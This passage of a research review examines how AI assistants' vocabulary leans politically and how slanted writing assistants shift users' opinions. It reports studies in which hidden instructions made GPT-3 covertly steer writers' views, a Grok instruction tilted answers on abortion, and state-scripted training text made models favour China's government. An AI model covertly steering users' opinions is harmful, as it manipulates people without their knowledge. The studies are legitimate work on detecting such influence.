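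Backlash also appeared in the 2007 survey, among immigrants and their children. Immigrants who read "illegal" were about 10 percentage points more likely to give the DREAM Act the strongest support than those who read "undocumented", and 14 points more likely than those who read "unauthorized". The children of immigrants reacted the same way, but less strongly. Merolla and colleagues had expected "illegal" to make people stricter. Their explanation is that people with strong views on a subject can resist a frame that runs against those views.

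Backlash requires the reader to recognise that a word is loaded. Many readers recognise this about "illegal immigrant" because there has been a public campaign against the term. There has been no such campaign against "slash", and readers who don't notice that it is loaded have no reason to push back. If backlash is common, results for the most notorious labels may understate the effect of less conspicuous words.

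### Why the immigration studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is a matter of precision, since a difference of 0.8 percentage points would be too small to detect in groups of 730 people. But we might expect a larger effect in the 2007 survey, where everyone saw one label or another, than in the AP study, which measured the effect of a modest change in what local papers printed. Several other explanations are possible, and each makes an assistant's situation look more like that of one study or the other.

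Repetition is the most obvious explanation. Survey respondents saw the label in a few short questions, but newspaper readers saw it, or stopped seeing it, over months and years. Djourelova found only a small and uncertain shift in the 2013 survey, taken in the year of the ban, and a clearer one from 2014 onwards. The effect was also stronger on frequent readers, as this explanation would predict. But repetition can't be essential, because a single mention of "amnesty" was enough to shift opinion in 2007. Someone who gets the news from an assistant every morning is in much the same position as the newspaper reader, while someone who asks it one question about immigration before an election is closer to the survey respondent.

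The setting may also matter. A survey question presents the label just as people have to give an opinion, and they may react to the pollster as much as to the subject. In the AP study, the label was in the news and the opinion question came later. The survey used the same wording in every county, so differences between counties must have come from something outside the questionnaire. Some of its answer options kept the phrase "illegal immigrants" after the ban. An assistant's answer is like a news article in that people usually read it for information and aren't then asked to rate a policy. But a user who types "illegal immigrants" into the question has already chosen a label, unlike a newspaper reader.

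Familiarity could explain why "amnesty" moved opinion when "illegal" did not. Merolla and colleagues argue that Americans already had a fixed picture of an illegal immigrant but knew little about particular bills, so the way a bill was described could influence them more. They also point out that "undocumented" was rare, appearing in only 3% of the stories they counted about people without legal status between 2007 and 2011, while "illegal" appeared in 96%. Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising* reports that online searches for "illegal" immigrants still outnumbered those for "undocumented" ones, by 3 to 1 in 2020 and 5 to 1 by 2024.

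The Chicago result doesn't fit this explanation well, because few residents can have thought much about welcoming ordinances, yet the framing had no effect. Unfamiliarity may make people easier to influence, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular phrase will influence them. This possibility is still a reason to be more concerned about assistants than these immigration studies alone would suggest, since people often consult assistants about subjects they don't know.

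I find the difference between labels and content the most convincing explanation. The AP's approved substitutes were phrases such as "living in the country illegally" or "without legal permission", rather than "undocumented". In AP-reliant outlets, these phrases made up for only about a fifth of the decline in "illegal immigrant". According to the American Economic Association, the AP's own reports mostly stopped mentioning legal status directly. Many readers therefore saw "immigrants" where they would once have seen "illegal immigrants".

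Replacing "illegal immigrants" with "immigrants" is a larger change than the one Merolla and colleagues tested, and other experiments suggest that it has a larger effect. When YouGov asked people directly, 22% had an unfavourable opinion of "immigrants", compared with 38% for "illegal immigrants". Djourelova also compiled results from six earlier survey experiments. In one, people's answers were 29% less negative when they read "immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants", but only 9% less negative when they read "undocumented immigrants". Of the five that compared labels for the same group, three found that a softer label reduced hostility by roughly 8 to 11%, and two, including the 2007 survey, found no effect. One of the three also found more hostility towards "illegal" or "undocumented" immigrants than towards "illegal aliens", supposedly the harshest term.

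On this reading, the two studies are mostly compatible. Replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" has a small and unreliable effect, while removing the reference to legal status has a larger one. The policy results also conflict less than they first appear to. Legalisation is the only policy both studies covered. Opposition to it fell slightly in AP-reliant counties, but Djourelova's estimate for any single year could be due to chance.

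If an assistant consistently chose "undocumented" over "illegal", the survey experiments would be the better guide, and they suggest that opinion on such a familiar subject would move little. If it wrote just "immigrants" whenever legal status was inconvenient to one side, the AP study would be the closer comparison, but the assistant would also be leaving out a fact.

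## How an assistant's vocabulary comes to lean one way

If an assistant regularly writes "undocumented" instead of "illegal", the cause could be in its training or in how it is being used. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adjust it to give answers people like. When someone uses the assistant, the company's instructions, the language of the conversation and the user's own wording also change how likely each word is. Any of these can produce the same lean, so to find the cause a researcher has to change one and hold the others fixed.

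### The text a model learns from

If "slash" appears more often than "trim" in the stories about councils in a model's training data, the model will initially assign "slash" a higher probability. An institution that publishes a lot about a subject and always uses the same phrases can therefore influence how models write about it.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese state media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. The state material consisted of about 530,000 newspaper articles scripted by the central government and about 199,000 articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with this material. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.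 Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. They trained some copies on scripted articles, some on other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and some on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and cited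 "people's democracy".

This is about the cleanest way to isolate the effect of training text, though Waight and colleagues don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models. They also rated how favourable whole answers were and didn't count words. The phrase "people's democracy" came with a different claim about China, so the example shows slant, but not a change in word choice alone.

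### What human raters reward

In post-training, people often compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result:

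P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here P_base is the probability of answer y to prompt x before tuning, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for "slash" by the formula for "trim" removes Z:

odds of "slash" after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(β × (reward for "slash" − reward for "trim"))

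A lean from the training text therefore survives unless the rewards happen to cancel it. Training can also amplify a slight preference among raters. If raters choose the "slash" version of a story 52.4% of the time, and the reward gap equals the logarithm of those odds, as in the usual method, the gap is only 0.096. A model that began at 50% then ends at 52.4% when β is 1, but at 72% when β is 10.

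In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied word choice in scientific English. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after it, and had each version write the rest. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words before post-training and 124.9 times after it, while "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Juzek and Ward then showed pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, to people in countries like those where companies often hire raters. Across 4,039 ratings, people chose the abstract with more of the model's favoured words 52.4% of the time.

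The result for "nuanced" fits less well. Its use rose more than any other word's, yet people chose the favoured version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that people may have noticed the word. The two versions of Llama also differ in more than preference tuning, so the word counts alone can't show that raters caused the change. A stricter test would be to train the same model twice on the same ratings, with the suspect words replaced by synonyms in one set. It's plausible that raters influence political vocabulary, but this is still a guess.

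There is better evidence that tuning leaves a model's earlier word preferences in place. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". They found a related difference across ten reward models and traced it to word probabilities in the pretrained models.

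Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about countries. They compared seven models before and after post-training on invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral. After it, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds on China to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. With only seven models, this pattern could be due to chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

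These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Bladon and Bent accept that an untuned model may have a lean that does not show when it is forced to choose between two countries. Post-training could reveal such a lean or create one. It uses example answers and company policies as well as human ratings, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

### The company's instructions

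Instructions are much easier to test than training, because anyone who has the text can delete a line and run the model again. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, did this with "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok gives background on a post. Its instructions are public, so the researchers could reproduce the feature outside X.

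They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run produced three one-sentence claims, and five runs per post gave 1,170 claims. Another model classed each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life. When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues define support bias as the difference between the two rates of support:

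support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

They estimated it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38.

The instructions contain four guidelines, and Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each in turn. One calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is online slang for not caring who disapproves). Without that line, the support bias was no longer distinguishable from zero. Adding it to the other three raised the bias by about 0.20, and no other guideline raised it significantly. The line applies to posts on any subject, so a general request about attitude tilted the answers on abortion.

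The audit measured the slant of claims, not word choice, but the deletion test would work just as well for vocabulary. A researcher could count how often "unborn child" and "fetus" appear in answers written with and without the guideline.

### The language of the conversation

When asked a question in Chinese, a model relies more heavily on what it learned from Chinese text. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants then judged which answer was more favourable to China's government, without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, so the Chinese answers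 were not more positive in general.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) extended the comparison to 112 languages. In each language, GPT, Claude and Gemini models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 responses. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian). The balance leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70.49) than in Russian (−44.97).

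Across 35 countries, the balance also correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages may have entered the training text in different amounts, but did not trace any of those messages to it.

Part of the pattern may arise because models process some languages poorly. The language closest to zero, at −27.31, was Sango, which is spoken in the Central African Republic and has little text online. A model that processes a statement poorly may give it a middling score, and middling scores on both sides move the balance towards zero, a shift that here counts as leaning towards Russia. Poor language processing can't easily explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models are trained on plenty of text in both.

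A model's lean doesn't always follow the language of the question. Bladon and Bent found that five of their seven post-trained models favoured China more when prompted in Chinese, but two favoured it less, and the overall shift could be due to chance. Translation also makes the cause harder to isolate, because political terms seldom have exact equivalents and the translator has to choose among inexact ones. Waight and colleagues' extra training avoids part of this problem. It made the model's answers more favourable to China's government in other languages too, most of all in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese, as we would expect if the training text were the cause.

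### The user's own words

The last influence is the vocabulary of the question. *Framing the Narrative* found that models' answers tended to follow it. The researchers tested ten models on ten disputes in the United States, Britain and Australia, including gun control and Brexit. Each question had two versions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models answered on a five-point scale or in free text, which other models then placed on the same scale.

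Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points. Changing the terms moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on the multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

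The researchers don't treat the paired terms as exact synonyms, so some of the shift may be a sensible response to a slightly different question. The study scored the position an answer took and didn't measure how often a model repeats the user's loaded term. It also didn't identify which stage of training makes models so responsive, and the researchers recommend comparing versions of one model from successive stages to find out.

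A single word can also change how a model carries out a task. For *We're Cooked!* (2026), Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The models rarely refused, and the language they chose varied with the word. For requests in Ukrainian or Georgian, all eight tended to choose Russian. Some variation was inevitable, because the four words differ in meaning and the models had no other indication of which language to use. But a user who received the recipe in Russian might not learn that the model had made a political guess.

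### When the user supplies a text to summarise

We can judge a summary's wording against its source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and in the interviews the most common was from negative to neutral. The four models, which include GPT-3.5, are now old and mostly small.

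Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the public browser features in Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity's Comet to summarize 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model rated the political lean of each article and summary. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% received calmer summaries.

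The figures for slant probably exaggerate the change. The rating model matched a human's labels for political lean 80% of the time, so some of the "slanted" articles were really neutral, and a faithful summary of one would count as an improvement. Total counts suffer less from this problem:

| Lean | Articles | Edge summaries | Chrome summaries | Comet summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
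| Neutral | 8,381 | 10,303 | 9,350 | 8,642 |
| Right | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |

Edge removed about half of the right-leaning texts and a quarter of the left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet reduced the left-leaning texts more, and Comet barely changed the number of right-leaning ones. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that summaries by nine models drifted towards the political centre, and that Grok 4 was the most likely to express a lean.

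Milder wording can still favour a side if it softens praise more often than criticism. In Xia and colleagues' data, 41% of articles favourable to Republicans received more neutral summaries, compared with 23% of articles critical of them. For Democrats, the two rates were about equal. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express praise and criticism in different ways. A report of a criminal conviction, for instance, is unflattering even when worded gently. The researchers could not determine the cause, which might be the model, the browser's instructions or what the summary left out. Running the same model on the same articles with and without the browser's instructions would separate some of these possibilities.

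### Deliberate steering and the problem of intent

A few cases of deliberate influence are on record. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot, Grok, had steered it towards a specific political topic. China's government scripted the newspaper articles that later turned up in training text, but it wrote them for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe their effect on models has so far been unintentional. Someone also instructed Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. The deletion test shows how that instruction changed answers about abortion, but not whether its author intended the change. None of these cases shows anyone setting out to replace one political word with a synonym.

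Skewed word choice alone is weak evidence of intent because it can arise by accident. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is steering its assistant's vocabulary, then finds a skew that deliberate steering would certainly produce and ordinary training would produce half the time. By Bayes' rule, this finding should raise the investigator's estimate only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. OpenAI's assistant used the word "goblin" far more often under one personality setting, which would have looked deliberate to anyone who had only the word counts.

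Gorovaia and colleagues similarly warn about their recipes that translating into Russian does not mean a model endorses a view of Russia, since the choice may reflect its training data or safety tuning. Even Qwen's large shift towards China after post-training could have several causes. Alibaba may have wanted it, its raters may have shared a view, or the example answers may have come from sources that favoured China. Distinguishing between these would require evidence from inside the company, such as the instructions it gave its raters.

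## What happens to people who write with a slanted assistant

People who write with a slanted assistant may carry its slant into their own text. Many email programs and word processors now suggest the next words of a sentence in grey text, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Researchers had already found that biased suggestions could change people's film and restaurant reviews. More recent experiments have tested whether writers also come to believe what the assistant helped them write. In all of these experiments, the researchers slanted whole suggestions rather than single words.

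### An assistant with a view on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment of this kind on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad.

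That instruction was not enough by itself, because when a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to do the same. Jakesch and colleagues added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side, as did 62% of its endings to sentences the writer had begun.

The slant carried over into the posts. Independent judges rated 28% of unaided writers' sentences as arguing that social media is good. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue this, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that social media is bad. Both "twice as likely" figures come from a logistic regression, so they probably describe odds. Doubling the odds would raise 28% to about 44%, not 56%.

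Participants were paid a fixed sum, so some may have wanted to finish quickly. The assistant's effect on the posts was largest among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

A survey after the writing task asked whether social media is good for society overall. Of the unaided writers, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Across all answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. A shift of 0.22 would make about 59 of every 100 users of the favourable assistant more positive about social media than the average unaided writer.

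Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose own view matched the model's, only 10% disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose view did not match, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed. Participants were also reluctant to say that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument; about 34% of the first group and 20% of the second did.

Both awareness figures have limitations. The question covers two things at once, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer it. The matching is also imperfect, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier view only at the end of the study, when the assistant had already shifted their answers slightly. Someone the assistant had persuaded could therefore count as having agreed with it from the start.

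### Five more topics, and a warning

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a larger study by an overlapping team, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues). The team ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, while others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered survey questions about testing, which the researchers mixed with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

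People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided writers. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The average would shift by half a point if half the people moved one point toward the assistant's position. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which would be ordinary for such a scale, the effect was around 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice that of 2023. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

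About 30% of the people with the assistant did not accept a single suggested word, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This is surprising because people who disagreed with the model in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accept nothing are probably harder for it to persuade. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which would also be true if the whole group's average had moved mainly because of everyone else.

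In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which were liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two topics, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of the unaided writers did not change.

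The earlier measurement is the main improvement on the 2023 design. It lets researchers compare each person's views before and after, and it records the original views before any suggestion could affect how people remember them. The mix of directions also matters, because a tool that could only push people left, or only right, might have been reinforcing an existing trend.

As in 2023, most people did not notice the slant. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

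Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because warnings have protected people against misinformation in other studies. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

How discouraging this is depends on what the warning said, and the press accounts differ. Naaman describes telling people that the assistant would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general caution like that helps writers little because it doesn't tell them which way to correct. A specific message, such as "this assistant has been set up to oppose the death penalty", would be a better test of whether warnings can work.

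The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If its four conditions (unaided, assistant only, warning before, and explanation after) were equal in size, each had about 275 people. With the same assumed spread of 1.2 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be up to 0.2 points. A warning that cut a half-point shift by a fifth, or 0.1 points, could easily have gone undetected. The result is therefore better evidence that warnings don't remove the effect than that they don't reduce it at all.

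### Why writing might change a writer's mind

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations, all from older research on how people's behaviour changes their attitudes. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between them, but some results fit one explanation better than another.

The simplest explanation is biased scanning. Suggestions bring one side's points to mind, and those points are still easy to recall when the writer takes the survey. This can happen without the writer accepting any suggestions, so we would expect views to shift even among people who rejected them all. But a list of the same arguments should then have a similar effect, and it had a smaller one.

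The researchers drew different conclusions from that comparison in the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint's summary, they attribute part of the influence to people putting biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published summary, which Neuroscience News reprints, they say only that easier recall does not fully explain the effect. The second claim is safer because the list differed from the assistant in other ways. People read the whole list at once before they began writing, whereas each suggestion appeared as they were wondering what to say next and continued the sentence they were writing.

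In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant and then watched a replay of their session with an interviewer. Many said that a suggestion had interrupted them before they had worked out their own point, and that they then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's positive view of social media and wrote rebuttals to it, so the suggestions still determined the subject.

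Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only the words people typed themselves were counted.

It is hard to separate cause from effect in those odds because the model continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone already writing about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the assistants were randomly assigned. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one devoted more to global connections.

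The second explanation is self-perception. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. A writer who looks back at four sentences against social media may conclude that they are rather against it. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions seems harder to explain this way, since they wrote every word themselves. But they too could be inferring their opinions from a slanted essay if suggestions also change what people type unaided, and there is some sign of this in the reanalysis.

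Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, which they see as some support for the idea that the influence works through behaviour. This evidence is weak, though, because people who agreed with the model from the start also accepted more of its suggestions.

The third explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* gives the example of someone who strongly opposes the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner. A writer who has accepted a sentence they don't quite believe could ease the discomfort by moving their opinion towards what the sentence says.

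In the classic test of cognitive dissonance, students write an essay against their own view. Those who feel they chose to do so are supposed to change their minds more than those who were told to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that choice made no difference when 39 laboratories repeated the test with 4,898 participants. Students who wrote against their own view still moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with students who wrote on a neutral subject. So writing in favour of a position does seem to shift attitudes, though the best-known explanation is now in doubt.

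Dissonance also fits poorly with what writers report. It requires some sense of conflict, but most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and had not affected them. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed that they had drifted from a neutral stance but "was fine with it".

Ordinary persuasion may also explain some of the effect. The suggestions contained arguments, some of them new to the writers, and several interviewees took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that persuasion explains all of it, because posts leaned towards the model's view from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should change minds gradually. But the first sentence people write doesn't reliably show when they changed their minds.

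An experiment could separate two of these explanations by showing people suggestions in favour of standardised tests while asking them to write an essay against the tests. Their opinions should move towards the suggestions if biased scanning is at work, and towards the essay if self-perception is.

### Doubts about the size and durability of the effect

Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are unlikely to explain these results. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. In the later study, participants who had just read a warning that the assistant was biased would presumably have tried to resist it if they wanted to please the researchers, but they shifted as much as the rest.

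A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. People who have just argued for standardised tests may feel awkward about opposing them in a survey a few minutes later, whatever they privately think. Williams-Ceci's description of dissonance allows for this, since in it people consciously adjust the attitude they report to match what they wrote. Unrelated questions in between may disguise the study's purpose, but participants can still remember what they wrote.

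Neither study included a follow-up survey some weeks later that appeared to come from someone else. Such a survey would help distinguish people who had changed their minds from people who wanted to seem consistent with what they had written. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their own experiment was probably temporary. Dolan reports that nobody yet knows whether the shift in the later study lasted, or whether repeated use would add to it. The baseline survey in the 2026 study took place weeks before the writing, so it doesn't measure how long the effect lasts afterwards.

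The assistants were also far more one-sided than most products, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do. They had difficulty keeping GPT-3 to the assigned opinion, which suggests that an ordinary autocomplete of that period would more often have reinforced the writer's existing view. However, participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while someone who drafts email with one may see thousands of its suggestions in a year.

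The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three studies, and the reanalysis of the 2023 sessions is not a replication because it uses the same data. In 2023, AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* reported that the team had found the effect again on a second topic. That may have been the standardised-testing experiment, which used a model from about that time. Jakesch and colleagues made their materials and data public, but no outside team appears to have published a replication, successful or failed, in 2025 or 2026.

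Within that group, the finding has held up well across six topics, three generations of OpenAI's models, and suggestions that leaned left or right. The direction of the immediate effect is therefore fairly well established, but its size in everyday use is uncertain because nobody has measured it with an assistant that people chose for themselves.

### From slanted sentences to slanted words

None of these experiments tested steering through word choice alone. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That suggestion states a position and gives a legal reason for it, so any change in the writer's opinion may have had nothing to do with word choice.

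A test of wording would keep the position and the reasons the same. Suppose residents of Ashby are writing to their newspaper about the library, and two versions of an assistant offer to finish a sentence. Both say that the council voted to reduce the library's hours from 50 a week to 35, but one uses the verb "trim" and the other uses "slash". Any later difference between the two groups' opinions of the council would be due to the verb.

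The proposed explanations imply different results for such a test. Biased scanning depends largely on new points coming to mind, and "slash" makes the cut sound harsher without adding an argument against it, so the effect should be much smaller than for whole suggestions. Under self-perception, a single word could have a larger effect, because a resident who finds "slash" in their own letter might take it as a sign of how angry they are.

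The interviews offer a little evidence on how writers treat individual words. People often reworded a suggestion to sound more like themselves while keeping its idea. One described this as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Another deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that social media is good for society, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. Writers who edit like this might remove a loaded word before it could influence them or their readers, but they might also keep "slash", since it doesn't sound like anyone's particular style. Some writers may never see the word at all. Two interviewees said that after a few sentences they had started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

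An experiment on single words would need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Jakesch and colleagues found, researchers need roughly 400 people in each of two groups. For a shift a quarter as large, they need about 6,300 in each group, more than twice the number who took part in the two 2026 experiments combined. A study of wording the size of the existing ones could easily miss a real effect.

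## What an assistant's rewriting does to a text and its readers

Slanted suggestions can change what writers believe, and an assistant's wording also reaches their readers. A resident who asks an assistant to improve a letter to the council about the library may get back a clearer letter that also sounds angrier or milder than the resident is. The council sees only the finished letter and will judge the writer by it.

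### How readers see the writer

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, tested this in Britain with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100. They rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from only one of these inputs. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and the one they had written.

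Writers edited the AI's text only 23% of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

The readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. With AI help, writers seemed 4.3 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.4 points more confident. Their paragraphs seemed 9.0 points clearer and 22.7 points more informative. The writers also seemed more optimistic, slightly less angry, better educated and richer. These figures leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have used the AI's.

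The three models changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount, an average of 8.3 or 8.4 points on a 100-point scale across the 20 attributes. What the writer gave the model made more difference. The average change was 10.2 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 9.8 when it received bullet points. When it received the full paragraph, the average change was 5.9 points if it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.5 if it was asked to "rewrite" it.

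Clearer prose may explain part of the apparent extremity. Readers tended to see clear and confident paragraphs as more extreme, perhaps because a muddled paragraph leaves them unsure which side the writer takes. But clarity can't explain all of it, because Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made readers' impressions less accurate when compared with the writers' own answers to the same questions.

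### Warnings, instructions and a filter

Writers did not want some of these changes. When rating how acceptable it would be for AI to alter their writing, they gave an average of 81 out of 100 for making it seem clearer and 35 for making their political opinions seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies, one aimed at the writers and two at the model.

The first was a pop-up warning, tested with 669 new writers, some of whom did not see it. In one version, writers read that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. In another, they read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third version combined the two. Writers who saw a warning had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing. No version reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

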